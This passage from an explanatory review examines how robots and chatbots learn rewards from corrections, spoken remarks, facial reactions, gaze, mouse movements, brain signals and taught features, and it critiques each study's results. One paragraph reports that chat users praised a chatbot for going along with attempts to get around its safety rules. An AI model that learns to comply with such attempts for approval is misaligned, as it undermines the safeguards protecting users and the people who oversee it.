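| Cone, puddle and car, three lanes | 0.450 | 0.418 | 0.347 | 23% |
| Several of each, four lanes | 0.319 | 0.288 | 0.206 | 35% |

According to the paper's abstract, QuickLAP reduces error by "over 70%" compared with both of the other methods, but this is true only in the cone-and-puddle scene. Averaged over the four scenes, the reduction is 59 per cent compared with the push alone and 44 per cent compared with the push and marks. The cone-and-puddle result is also the least certain. Its reported standard error of 0.109 is impossible for an average of 0.076, because the errors being averaged can't be negative. The figure is probably a standard deviation, and either way the error must have varied a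 lot between remarks.

Adding even a vague remark to the push cut the error by nearly half. Averaged over the scenes, the error was 0.514 for the push alone, 0.277 with "Be careful" and 0.167 with "Steer clear of the cone". "Be careful" contains almost no information, so GPT-4o must have worked out most of the answer from the feature changes and its general knowledge of driving. When the researchers removed the feature changes and current weights from the prompts, the error rose significantly because GPT-4o could no longer tell what the vague remarks were about.

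This would work less well for a driver with unusual tastes. The simulated driver always wanted to avoid cones, which is what most people would guess about somebody who swerves near one. If a driver who had just washed the car swerved to avoid a puddle near a cone and said "Be careful", GPT-4o might still choose the cone. None of the simulations included such a driver.

In a second simulation, a robot arm carried a block past an obstacle. The simulation used seven features, including clearance from the obstacle, nearness to the target and speed, and the remarks included "Go left" and "AHH!". The error was 0.102 for the push alone, 0.044 for QuickLAP and 0.043 for a version that used only the spoken change in the update. GPT-4o still received the feature changes in that last version, so it isn't really a test of language alone. But once GPT-4o had that information, adding the push to the formula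 gained nothing, and the same was true in the driving scenes.

### Real drivers

The results with people are weaker. In a pilot study, 12 expert users corrected the simulated arm with a hand-held controller while explaining themselves aloud. Both versions with language did better than the push alone, with little difference between them.

The main study had 15 non-experts, who drove the simulated car with a steering wheel and pedals. Each watched the driving they were supposed to teach, corrected the car, and then watched what it had learned. The error was 0.46 for QuickLAP, 0.57 for language alone and 0.58 for corrections alone. QuickLAP was significantly better than both (p = 0.015 and p = 0.040), so the corrections now contributed something that the language model couldn't supply. But QuickLAP reduced the error by only 21 per cent compared with corrections alone, whereas the reduction with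 the simulated driver averaged 54 per cent in the same three scenes.

Participants ranked QuickLAP above both alternatives, and found it more understandable and more collaborative than corrections alone. They did not find it significantly easier to use or more predictable, and it averaged only 2.5 and 2.8 on these seven-point scales. Speaking while steering is extra work, and recording the remark, transcribing it and running both prompts took about three to six seconds. A car at 50 kilometres an hour covers roughly 40 to 80 metres in that time. The researchers expect smaller models to cut the delay to less than a second.

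One participant told the car to "stay away" from an obstacle while steering towards it by mistake. Abi Nader and colleagues report that QuickLAP balanced the two signals and did not learn the wrong preference. In the formula, the result depends on the confidence. If the turn lowers the cone feature by 0.4 and the proposed change is +2, a confidence of 0.75 raises the weight by 1.76, but a confidence of 0.25 lowers it by 0.16.

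### "Move to the right lane"

The simulated remarks were mostly about things on the feature list, but non-experts often said things like "move to the right lane", which doesn't correspond to any single feature. Such a remark gives the action the driver wants now but not the reason for it, which the reward has to capture. The lane feature measures how well the car stays in the centre of its lane, and it has the same value in every lane. If GPT-4o marks that feature and proposes a higher weight, the car will learn to stay centred in whichever lane it is in, including the one with the cone.

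The researchers say that in such cases QuickLAP relies more on the correction, which is probably why it did better than language alone with these participants. But this works only if GPT-4o reports low confidence and also marks the cone feature. If GPT-4o leaves that feature unmarked, the prior's precision of a million blocks the correction as well, and the car learns nothing about cones.

The problem is worse when the person cares about something that isn't on the list. If a driver brakes and says "Watch out for the dog!", GPT-4o can understand the word "dog", but it can only reply with numbers for the six features. If it marks none of them, the weights stay the same, which is at least safe. If it treats the dog as an obstacle and marks cones, the car will drive more carefully around cones but not around dogs. Language helps QuickLAP choose among the listed features, but it can't add a new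 one. The experiments give little evidence of how often this would matter, because the driving that participants had to teach came from weights on the listed features.

Abi Nader and colleagues acknowledge that features may be hard to specify in advance. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), a later paper from the same laboratory, describes a system in which remarks can add, broaden or remove features, while demonstrations set the weights.

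A robot can also learn from corrections without a hand-chosen list of features. In *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025) have people watch one trajectory and say how to improve it, for example "move farther from the stove". They train neural networks to encode trajectories and sentences as lists of numbers, so that the difference between two trajectories' encodings lines up with the encoding of a sentence describing that difference. The robot can then infer from a remark which direction increases the reward, even though nobody has programmed a feature for stoves. In user studies, this method scored 23.9 per cent higher in subjective ratings than one in which people chose between trajectories. But the training requires many pairs of trajectories with descriptions, and the robot will probably respond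 poorly to kinds of difference that those descriptions don't cover.

### When the language model is too confident

QuickLAP's formula divides credit sensibly only if the confidence is calibrated, meaning high when the proposed change is nearly right and low when it isn't. Abi Nader and colleagues state this as an assumption and say their results suggest it is appropriate. But none of their comparisons tests the confidence separately. The version without it also omits the proposed changes, so either omission could explain its higher error. Rerunning the experiments with every confidence fixed at 0.5 would show whether the confidence values help.

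*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt the assumption. It tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, on several sets of questions. On average, the models were 88 per cent confident in their answers and right 79 per cent of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones. On the hardest questions about how long a person would live, they reported 34 per cent confidence when the true probability was about 10 per cent.

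If GPT-4o is overconfident about hard remarks in the same way, QuickLAP will overweight its output most when the remark is vague, which is when the push is most needed. The spoken change makes up about 1 per cent of the update at a confidence of 0.10 and 21 per cent at 0.34.

Replacing GPT-4o with a stronger model may not solve this. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 frontier models in *ConfidenceBench* and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated. Several did worse than a calibrated baseline that guesses at random.

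Both studies used confidence to mean the probability that an answer is right. In QuickLAP, the number's meaning is less clear. With the scale set to 1, a confidence of 0.75 in the formula means that the proposed change is typically off by about a third of a unit of weight. The prompt doesn't explain this to GPT-4o and only instructs it to be conservative. So even a model perfectly calibrated on quiz questions could give confidences far too high or too low for the formula. The researchers suggest giving the model labelled examples, or using conformal prediction, which sets the margin of error from a record of past mistakes. Either would require remarks from people whose true weights are already known.

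## Faces, gaze, mouse movements and brain signals

Explaining a correction to QuickLAP takes effort, but people frown, look away and hesitate without being asked. Several groups have built systems that learn from these reactions. The designers again choose the features, but many of them now describe the person's reaction, such as how far the eyebrows move or how long the eyes stay on a paragraph.

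Features of a reaction can help predict whether a person liked what the robot did, but not which aspect of it they liked. Suppose the pizza robot fetches the cheese too early and also spills some, and the person frowns. A program that interprets faces estimates the reward at −2. If the robot has one feature for early cheese and one for spills, it learns only that:

w_early + w_spill = −2

Weights of −2 and 0 fit this as well as −1 and −1. If the robot later fetches the cheese early without spilling it, and the program estimates −0.5 from the person's face, the weights must be −0.5 for fetching it early and −1.5 for spilling it. So the robot still needs a list of features for its own behaviour, and that behaviour must vary enough to show the effect of each feature separately.

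### From faces to rewards

*The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes an early two-stage system. A neural network first learns to estimate rewards from people's reactions to a task with known rewards. A robot then uses that network on a task where it doesn't know the rewards.

For the first stage, 17 people watched a simulated taxi drive around a grid. The taxi gained 6 points for picking up a passenger, and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and 5 for hitting a parked car. The participants' pay depended on the taxi's score, so they had a reason to care. The researchers said they were recording the participants' reactions for research, but did not say that a machine would learn from those reactions.

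A camera took 30 images a second, and a program called OpenFace measured head position and facial movements in each one. The researchers also calculated how fast the head moved back and forth to detect nods and shakes. The network received a short window of these measurements, which extended past the event because some reactions come late. It estimated the probability of each score the taxi could have just received (−5, −1 or +6).

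The network received no information about the game, so it can be used on other tasks, but it can't identify what a reaction was about. The taxi got this information from a hand-chosen list of three events, one for each type of object. It was given the three possible rewards but not which object had which, so it had to choose between six possible assignments.

Suppose the taxi drives into an orange object, and the network gives probabilities of 0.6 for −5, 0.3 for −1 and 0.1 for +6. After a blue object, the probabilities for the same rewards are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. The assignment with orange at −5 and blue at +6 scores 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The scores of all six assignments add up to 0.76, so the taxi gives this one a probability of 0.36 / 0.76, or about 0.47. With each new reaction, the taxi multiplies the scores by the new probabilities.

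Cui and colleagues measured success with Kendall's τ (tau), which is 1 for a perfect ranking and averages 0 for random guesses. A ranking of three objects with one neighbouring pair swapped scores 0.33. The network ranked the objects significantly better than chance on recordings held back from training (p = 0.0024). The six researchers also tried the task, watching participants' faces without knowing which object was which. They averaged only 0.21, with individual scores from −0.18 to 0.57, so people vary a lot in how well they can read a stranger's face.

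Ten new people then watched a taxi that learned from their faces during the session. It scored better than a taxi driving at random in nine of the ten sessions, and in seven it ended up favouring an assignment that leads to the best driving. A random guess would probably do this about a third of the time, since two of the six assignments give passengers the +6.

The researchers also used the network to rank eight recordings of a robot arm sorting rubbish from the reactions of 14 of the original participants. After averaging across people, they got a τ of 0.70 (p = 0.034). This result is good evidence that a mapping from faces to rewards can transfer to a different task, but they had already trained the network on these people's faces.

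### What was the reaction about?

The people in these experiments only watched, but somebody who works alongside a robot also reacts to their own successes and mistakes. In the AIhub interview, Candon describes a clip of a woman playing Space Invaders with a computer-controlled partner. She looks confused and upset just after an alien hits her spaceship and she loses a life for the first time. A partner that learned only from her face would have wrongly taken her expression as negative feedback on its own play. A single clip doesn't show how often this kind of misreading occurs.

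The clip comes from an experiment in *Nonverbal Human Signals Can Help Autonomous Agents Infer Human Preferences* (Candon, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The researchers analysed data from 194 people who each played two games. In one, the partner came over to help while it still had enemies on its own side of the screen, and in the other it cleared its own side first. The researchers turned each player's webcam recording into 59 features per game describing eye, head and face movements. They trained four standard types of classifier on these features to predict which partner the player preferred, if either.

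The table shows the best F1 score for each type. This score reflects both missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1. Always predicting the most common answer would score 0.25.

| Classifier | Survey answers | Survey and reactions | With game or personal data as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Random forest | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Neural network | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
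| Nearest neighbours | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.54 |

Adding reactions improved three of the four classifiers, but the gains are small and probably overstated. The researchers considered 20 ways of preparing the reaction features, compared with four for the survey answers, and reported the best result for each combination. Trying more versions raises the best score even when the extra data are useless. All the models used the survey answers, which included whether the player liked the partner's behaviour, so the study doesn't show how well a classifier would do using faces alone.

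Timing can help link a reaction to its cause. Some versions of the classifiers compared the player's face during the partner's visits with her face during the rest of the game. They counted about seven seconds before and after each visit as part of the visit. But if the player loses a life during a visit, timing alone will still link her expression to the partner.

A record of the game helps more. Suppose that a lost life makes players look upset 60 per cent of the time, an unwanted visit does so 20 per cent of the time, and they look upset for unrelated reasons 5 per cent of the time, all independently. If a player looks upset during a visit and hasn't lost a life, her expression favours "unwanted" over "welcome" by a factor of 4.8. If she has just lost a life, the factor drops to 1.1, so the partner should learn almost nothing from her expression. A robot in a kitchen wouldn't have such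 a complete record, and might not know that the person was frowning at a text message.

Even a reaction that is about the robot can be hard to interpret. People sometimes smile when a robot makes a mistake. In *Towards Better Robot Learners*, Candon also reports that people's earlier experience with a robot affects how they react to it. Someone might laugh the first time the robot drops the cheese and scowl the third time.

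### Mouse and eye movements

Chatbot companies have a similar shortage of explicit feedback, since only 1 to 3 per cent of users press buttons such as thumbs up or thumbs down. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, tested whether mouse and eye movements could supply the missing feedback. They collected 1,336 question-and-answer interactions from 59 paid online workers. In 695 of these, the worker saw answers from two language models side by side and stated which was better. The website recorded the mouse's position and estimated from the webcam where the worker was looking, about ten times a second.

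The researchers calculated features such as:

- how far into each answer the worker got
- how long the worker spent on each answer
- the average position in the answer during each of 20 periods
- the difference in time between the left and right answers

The researchers calculated most of these features once for the eyes and once for the mouse, and added the lengths of the question and answers. They used a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to predict which answer the worker preferred. They first trained it on all the data and kept the 50 features it relied on most.

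They left out which language model wrote the answer, whether the prompt asked for bullet points, and who the five most active workers were, because the forest either didn't use this information or did worse with it. Most of the average positions were also outside the top 50, except those near the beginning and end.

| Information used | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Text only, with a language model | 55% |
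| All features | 61% |
| Top 50 features | 64% |
| Top 50, without gaze | 63% |
| Top 50, without mouse | 61% |

The headline gain of nine percentage points, from 55 to 64, is probably too high because the researchers chose the top 50 features using all the data, including the comparisons on which they later tested the forest. The version with all the features avoids this problem and gains about five points. Before the researchers removed low-quality data, 27 workers had done 80 per cent of the tasks, so the forest was probably also tested on people it had trained on.

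Workers tended to prefer the answer they read further into. How far they read helps predict which answer they will choose, but not whether they liked its tone, examples or accuracy. Predicting that requires features of the answers themselves. How much the mouse matters depends on the website's design. Long answers didn't fit in their boxes, so workers had to move the mouse there to scroll. For short answers, the forest relied much more on gaze.

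Chang and colleagues then used the predicted preferences to train eight small language models. Another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, scored their answers from 1 to 10 before and after training. The average improvement was 0.12 with predictions from text alone and 0.35 with the mouse features. Adding gaze cut the improvement to 0.19, even though gaze had made the predictions slightly more accurate. The researchers suspect that the forest overfitted to noise in the gaze data.

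Training on the workers' stated choices gave an improvement of only 0.11, even though the forest's predictions were of those same choices. This doesn't show that mouse movements are better evidence than asking people, because the researchers used a different training method for the stated choices. The method for predictions gives more weight to confident predictions, and the workers didn't state how confident they were.

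### Brain signals

When people notice a mistake, their brains produce a characteristic electrical response called an error-related potential, which electrodes on the scalp can detect. In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Kim, Shin and Lee (2025) used this response as part of a robot's reward. They trained a decoder on public recordings from 12 people who had watched a real robot make mistakes. For each recording, the decoder estimates the probability p that the person noticed an error. The robot receives its task reward plus 1 − p multiplied by a weight.

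The researchers trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a can and carry it past obstacles, replaying earlier recordings of real brain signals as feedback. The decoder was typically 70 to 90 per cent accurate, so the experiment tests whether an arm can learn from error signals that are often wrong. Nobody watched the arm, so it doesn't test whether people would produce useful signals while watching it learn.

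Late in training, the arm succeeded 39 per cent of the time with the brain signals and never with the task reward alone. It succeeded 54 per cent of the time with a reward designed by hand to keep it near an ideal path. Kim and colleagues present the method as a way to learn preferences such as keeping a safe distance from obstacles. But they defined the ideal path themselves, so the results don't show that the arm learned what any of the 12 people preferred.

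They tried weights of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 on the brain signal, and 0.7 worked best. In a follow-up, *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (Kim, Shin and Jang, 2025), a simulated arm again learned from the same 12 people's recordings, but with a slightly different reward:

R = R_task + α(0.5 − p)

| Weight on the brain signal (α) | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 22% |
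| 0.1 | 33% |
| 0.2 | 30% |
| 0.3 | 37% |
| 0.4 | 26% |
| 0.5 | 14% |

This time the best weight was 0.3, and 0.5 was worse than no brain signal. The success rates varied so much between runs that the smaller differences may be due to chance. We also can't directly compare the two papers' weights, because both the reward formula and the training time changed. An engineer would have to tune the weight for each new task.

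The arm had the fewest collisions at α = 0.5, and the researchers think the strong signal made it too cautious. One possible reason is that the formula can reward hovering. If p is 0.2 whenever the arm does nothing wrong, then at this α it earns 0.15 per step while hovering. Over 100 steps that adds up to 15, which could be comparable to the reward for finishing the task.

### Complaints in chat logs

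Unlike a frown or a brain signal, a written complaint can identify the problem. One user in Liu, Zhang and Choi's *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) asks a chatbot to label the y-axis of a plot. The researchers call this implicit feedback, but by the test of purpose it is explicit, because the user means to tell the chatbot what to fix. (The user probably isn't trying to train the next version.)

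Liu and colleagues read 109 conversations from two large collections and labelled the feedback in every user message after the first. More than half of these messages contained feedback, and it was rarely positive. They also had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, look for feedback. It found only 36 per cent of the messages with feedback, and 39 per cent of the messages it flagged contained none.

Praise was a poor guide to good answers. In one of the collections, many of the prompts that led to praise were attempts to get around the chatbot's safety rules, and users praised it for going along with these attempts. A system rewarded for praised answers would learn to go along with such attempts more often.

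The researchers first trained two small language models to give more answers like those that users had praised and fewer like those they had criticised. The results were mixed, and one model got worse on WildBench, a test with long, complex questions. They then had GPT-4o-mini rewrite criticised answers to address the complaint, and trained the small models on the rewrites. For comparison, they trained the same models on new answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote without seeing the complaint. Using the complaint gave better scores in three of four cases on MT-Bench, a test with short questions, but worse ones in all four cases on WildBench. In the worst case, the score fell from 51.7 to 31.8. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained to guess what users left unsaid may follow clear instructions less closely.

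So complaints can show where a chatbot disappoints people, but this study gives little reason to train on them without further checks. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) recommends ignoring unclear reactions and trusting a user's verdict only when the user can check the result. It also suggests learning from what people do afterwards, since a customer may thank a chatbot and then buy nothing, or buy something and return it a week later.

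### Effort, privacy and consent

The best argument for using reactions is that they show dissatisfaction too mild for people to bother reporting. Candon gives the example of somebody who wants pepperoni under the cheese. If the robot brings the cheese first, they may not think it worth pressing "bad job", but they might roll their eyes. People react like this anyway, so the robot gets extra information without giving them more to do.

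Recording these signals can take effort. Workers in Chang and colleagues' study had to calibrate the eye tracker in every session and keep their heads inside a green box on the screen. Recording brain signals requires a cap of electrodes. Candon and colleagues excluded 166 of the 360 people they recruited for the Space Invaders study, for reasons that included poor connections and too little usable video.

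People also differ in how they react, so a system may work worse for people unlike those it was trained on. The Space Invaders players all lived in the United States, 78 per cent were women, and their average age was 27. Cui and colleagues suggest training on each user, which could reduce this problem. But a new user would first have to watch a robot do a task with known rewards, and care about the outcome.

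The privacy risks are greater than with buttons, because people can't easily choose which reactions to reveal. Cui and colleagues warn that a company could record people's faces while they watch political messages, infer their views and make the messages more persuasive. Mouse tracking needs no camera, so users are even less likely to notice it. The researchers in the face and mouse studies asked participants for consent, and Chang and colleagues did not store any video, but a commercial product might lack both safeguards.

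Informed consent also changes the signal. Once people know that a robot adapts to their facial expressions, some will exaggerate a frown to get their way, and others will hide their reactions. Cui and colleagues avoided this by waiting until after the experiment to tell participants how the recordings would be used. That may be acceptable in a short experiment with a debriefing, but not for a robot in somebody's home. Its designers would have to tell people what it records and accept that some reactions will become deliberate.

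For future work, Candon proposes using reactions to decide when to ask for explicit feedback. This is less ambitious than estimating a reward from a face, but it suits what reactions can show. If the robot sees a frown after it brings the cheese, it can ask what was wrong instead of guessing. If the person was frowning at a text message, the robot has only asked one unnecessary question.

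## Teaching a robot a feature it lacks

A robot that asks what was wrong can use the answer only if it concerns something the robot measures. If an arm carrying coffee has features for height and tilt but none for the laptop, changing the weights won't make it avoid the laptop. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (FERL), Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021) have the person teach the missing feature. When a low β suggests that the listed features can't explain a push, the robot asks for feature traces, which the person gives by moving the arm.

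A feature trace is a movement from a place where the missing feature is strong to a place where it is weak. To teach closeness to the laptop, the person holds the robot's hand over the middle of the laptop and guides it outwards until the distance feels comfortable. They repeat this in several directions and from several heights, which shows the robot that height doesn't matter. They don't have to give each position a number, which people do unreliably.

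### From traces to a feature

A neural network learns to turn a state s into a feature value φ(s). For training, the researchers pair every state in a trace with every later state in the same trace. The network's values imply a probability that the earlier state s has more of the feature than the later state s′:

P(s > s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)))

This is the Boltzmann choice model with two options and a β of 1, but with a feature in place of the reward. It tolerates a shaky hand, because a few states in the wrong order only make the trace less probable. Training makes the following loss as small as possible:

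L = −Σ log P(s > s′) − λ Σ [log P(s > s′) + log P(s′ > s)]

The first sum covers the ordered pairs. Suppose the network gives 0.2 to a state above the laptop and 0.7 to a later one 20 centimetres away. P is then 0.38, and the pair adds 0.97 to the loss. If the two values were swapped, which is the correct order, the pair would add only 0.47.

The second sum pairs the start of each trace with the starts of the others, and the end of each with the other ends. Its terms are smallest when both states have the same value. Without this sum, the values could fall from 1 to 0.6 along one trace and from 0.4 to 0 along another, although both traces began above the laptop. λ sets how much these pairs count. They need extra weight because ten traces of 39 states, the average length in the experiments, produce 7,410 ordered pairs but only 90 equal ones.

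Some features don't fit this pattern. For example, a robot might have to avoid hitting two objects and, less urgently, avoid passing between them. A trace that begins between the objects starts at an intermediate feature value, so people can rate the feature at its start and end from 0 to 10.

### From a feature to a weight

The robot learns from the traces what to measure, but not how much it matters. It therefore adds the new feature with a weight of 0 and returns to the push it couldn't explain. If this is the push from the earlier desk example, closeness to the laptop now changes more than any other feature, so the one-feature rule adjusts only that weight, which reaches the correct −1.2 after three such pushes.

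The robot can also start with no features. In their longer 2022 paper, Bobu and colleagues have the person teach every feature with traces and then demonstrate the whole task a few times. The robot then updates the weights much as it does after a push, but it compares the demonstrations with paths that score well under its current weights. This usually worked better than learning a reward directly from raw states, though the results were less clear when novices had taught the features in a simulator.

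### Traces on a real arm

An expert who knew the algorithm taught a seven-joint robot arm six features, including height above the table, keeping the cup upright and closeness to the laptop. Bobu and colleagues checked the learned values at 10,000 positions across the arm's reach, many of them far from any trace. With ten traces, most of the learned features closely resembled the true ones, but the network learned only the general shape of the feature involving a pair of objects.

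The researchers still had to choose the network's inputs. They started with 27 numbers for the positions of the joints and objects. When they added nine more for the orientation of the hand, the network picked up accidental correlations, and some features got much worse. They therefore gave it either positions or orientations, depending on the feature. A program that made this choice automatically was right about 85 per cent of the time. With only the nine numbers that mattered, the network could also learn the fine detail of the two-object feature. But no number of traces could teach it that only a full cup is dangerous, because none of its inputs measures how full the cup is.

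The researchers then compared FERL with a network that learned the whole reward from demonstrations and raw states. In each of three tasks, the robot knew two features and lacked a third. The other network was also given the known features, and its demonstrations averaged 61 states, longer than FERL's traces. FERL's reward was closer to the true one for every amount of data up to ten traces or demonstrations (p < 0.0001). It improved with more data, while the other network showed no such trend. FERL also produced better paths on 100 random pairs of starting points and goals (p = 0.0001).

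One likely reason is that traces start above the laptop, while a good demonstration avoids that space and so contains little information about how bad it is. The test also suited FERL, since the true reward was a weighted sum that included the feature the expert taught.

Twelve people with technical backgrounds later taught three of the features in a simulator, dragging the arm with a cursor because the pandemic ruled out sessions with the real arm. Each gave ten traces per feature. The resulting features had much lower errors than random ones (p < 0.0001) and did not differ significantly from the expert's (p = 0.0964), though the researchers still expect novices to do somewhat worse than experts. Rewards learned from the novices' features and an expert's pushes were closer to the true rewards than those of the network trained on expert demonstrations (p < 0.0001).

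Bobu and colleagues told participants which features to teach. In a home, FERL could detect that a feature was missing, but the person would have to know what it was and how to show it. That is easy when the feature concerns a laptop but hard when it is as abstract as comfort, which the researchers say people may not know how to teach.

### Learning without a list

Mehta and Losey avoid this problem by dropping the list of features. A neural network scores each state directly, and a path's reward is the sum of those scores. The network learns from demonstrations, corrections and comparisons by treating what the person did as better than an alternative.

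For a demonstration, the program makes slightly bent copies of the demonstrated path and trains the network to prefer the original. A correction should score higher than both the robot's original movement and bent copies of the correction. For a comparison, the path the person picked should score higher than the other. In each case, the probability that the network gets the order right has the same form as in FERL, but it applies to the reward itself.

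The bent copies turn one demonstration into many comparisons, but nobody has checked that the copies are worse than the original. If the person carries the cup past the laptop at a distance of 30 centimetres, a copy that passes at 40 centimetres counts as worse, even if the person would have liked it just as much. The robot can use later comparisons to fix such errors. It trains three networks and asks about pairs of paths on which the networks disagree.

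Mehta and Losey compared this method with FERL and with Coactive, which only learns weights for the features it has. Ten simulated people taught a real arm three tasks, each with one feature for the goal and another for how to get there. Each simulated person gave one demonstration and 19 corrections. The table shows how the method without a list performed by the end, measured by regret.

| Features given to the robot | Stay near the table | Avoid the laptop | Keep the cup upright |
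|---|---|---|---|
| All | similar to both | similar to Coactive, worse than FERL | worse than both |
| Goal only | similar to Coactive, better than FERL | better than both | better than both |
| None | better than both | better than both | better than both |

A list of features can therefore help or hurt, depending on whether it is complete. The same pattern appeared with 500 simulated people who gave one demonstration and answered ten comparisons. A robot that learned weights for all three relevant features did best. A robot that lacked one of them got worse as it received more answers, because it fit each answer using only the two features it had.

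The poor results for FERL are surprising, because it received ten traces for each missing feature on top of the other 20 inputs. The paper also describes the traces inconsistently, and at one point states that FERL learned the missing feature from the first four interactions. The evaluations differed too, since Bobu and colleagues tested rewards across the arm's whole reach, while Mehta and Losey measured the path that the robot learned for the task. A network could learn to carry a cup well across one desk without learning a measure of closeness to laptops that works elsewhere. Nobody has shown that this explains the difference in results, but testing both methods on new desks would help to settle it.

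Fifteen people also taught a robot arm with Mehta and Losey's method, using two demonstrations, two corrections and two comparisons. Teaching the robot and watching it do the task took roughly ten minutes. The method had lower regret than all three alternatives on one task, and lower regret than two of them on the other two tasks. But none of the alternatives used a list of features, so the study doesn't show whether doing without one helps when real people teach the robot.

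With FERL, people have to give about ten traces for each missing feature, but they get a weight they can read. If the robot keeps too far from the laptop, its owner can check whether the laptop weight is too large. The feature itself is a neural network, which people can check only by plotting its values. Mehta and Losey's method doesn't add or clarify features. It needs no traces, and nobody has to notice that a feature is missing. But it doesn't produce a laptop weight, so if it learns something wrong, the mistake is harder to identify. Mehta and Losey say they can't guarantee that the learned behaviour is safe around people unless designers add limits, for example on speed.

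Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021) combine the two approaches in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*. They kept four hand-chosen features for a simulated car (staying in lane, speed, heading and avoiding collisions) and added one that a neural network learned from comparisons. Fifteen licensed drivers each compared 100 pairs of routes. On 75 further pairs, the extra feature improved predictions by 2 to 21 per cent for every driver except the one whose choices were already the easiest to predict.

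This method adds a feature without anyone having to notice that one is missing, but it doesn't name the feature. One driver's learned feature combined heading, staying on the road and distance from the other car, so its weight doesn't show how much the driver cared about any one of these. The network initially received the distance to the other car but not its direction, so it couldn't represent a preference for being in front. When Katz and colleagues added an input for whether that distance was growing or shrinking, the same driver's feature favoured being ahead.

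### Asking about a listed feature

Sometimes the right feature is on the list, but the person's behaviour doesn't reveal its weight. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng and colleagues (2024) address this by asking people which features of an example they like, as well as which of two examples they prefer. This helps with features already on the list, but the person has to recognise which of them matter.

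In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot works out which feature to ask about. Suppose somebody demonstrates carrying coffee five times. The cup stays almost perfectly upright, but its distance from the laptop ranges from 10 to 60 centimetres. The robot infers that the person may not have been paying attention to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations that focus on it.

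The researchers simulate people who attend to different sets of features to work out how much variation in a feature suggests that a person is neglecting it. For each feature, the simulations give one distribution of variances for people who attend to it and another for people who don't. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to find the set of neglected features that best explains the variances it has observed. It needs the simulations because a variance in degrees of tilt can't be compared directly with one in centimetres.

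The difficulty is that a person who doesn't care about the laptop will produce the same variation as one who cares but was concentrating on the cup. Merker and colleagues give each feature its own β:

P(ξ | w) ∝ exp(β₁w₁Φ₁(ξ) + β₂w₂Φ₂(ξ) + … + βₙwₙΦₙ(ξ))

As in the ordinary choice model, β and the weight appear only as a product, so the model predicts the same demonstrations for neglect (a β of 0) and indifference (a weight of 0).

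For example, suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.5 that the person attended to the laptop, 0.3 that they cared but neglected it, and 0.2 that they were indifferent. It then sees a variance that is ten times as likely without attention as with it. The probabilities change to 0.09, 0.55 and 0.36. The robot can be fairly sure the person wasn't attending to the laptop, but neglect is still 1.5 times as likely as indifference. More demonstrations of the same kind won't change that ratio.

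Merker and colleagues have two ways of dealing with this problem. Before looking for neglected features, they ask a language model, GPT-5.2, which features a typical person would consider necessary for the task. This should stop the robot from asking about a fork that happens to be on the table. But it works less well for people with unusual preferences. The robot will still ask about coffee near an old, broken laptop when the person doesn't mind, and it won't ask about the fork even if the person treasures it.

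The request itself can also distort the demonstrations. The robot names the feature it is unsure about and asks the person to demonstrate the task while focusing on it. This should help someone who had neglected the laptop, but someone who doesn't care about the laptop may assume it must matter and steer around it. Because the robot gives the new demonstrations a high β for the named feature, it will then learn a preference the person doesn't have. Merker and colleagues suggest that a future version could first ask whether the feature matters. That seems a better question to start with, since a "no" would settle it.

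Low variance can also mislead. If the laptop was always in a far corner during the demonstrations, the cup's distance from it may have barely varied, whatever the person wanted. The robot could mistake this for the person paying careful attention to that distance, and never ask.

In simulations, robots that asked about the suspicious feature generally learned better rewards than ones that asked about random features. Twelve people then taught a real robot arm to carry a mug. The robot either named the feature it was unsure about, showed its current path, or just asked for demonstrations. The table shows how the new demonstrations changed the score of the learned reward, on a scale where 1 is the gap between the best and worst test paths.

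| What the robot did | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Named the feature | +0.021 |
| Showed its current path | −0.016 |
| Gave no guidance | −0.018 |

Naming the feature did significantly better than either alternative (p < 0.001), but the gain was small and depended on how the robot used the demonstrations. The robot gave extra weight to the named feature only in the first condition, because only that condition gave it information about what people were supposed to focus on. Without this weighting, the score in the first condition fell by 0.017, about as much as in the others. When the researchers applied the weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. So the explanation helped mainly by changing how the robot interpreted the demonstrations that followed.

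People also interpreted the request in different ways. When the robot was unsure about distance from the laptop, some showed it how to work at a safe distance, while others moved the mug as far away as they could. The researchers suggest showing a picture of the intended behaviour alongside the name.

The study didn't test the detection method or the problem of indifference, because the researchers told every participant to care about four things, including staying away from electronics, and the robot always named the right feature. The method also clarifies only features already on the list. It detects gaps in what the robot has learned about them, so if the list has no laptop feature, there is no variance to calculate and nothing to ask about.

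### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

A push on the robot's arm is ambiguous because it can change several coupled features at once. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) let the person rearrange the objects instead. The robot repeats the same movement in a virtual scene while the person moves an object, such as a laptop, until the path is acceptable.

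This isolates one cause for the same reason that the cup's tilt cancelled out at the desk. The robot's speed, posture and path length are identical before and after the edit, and so are the arm's distances from the other objects, which haven't moved. None of these can explain it. Only features that involve the laptop are different.

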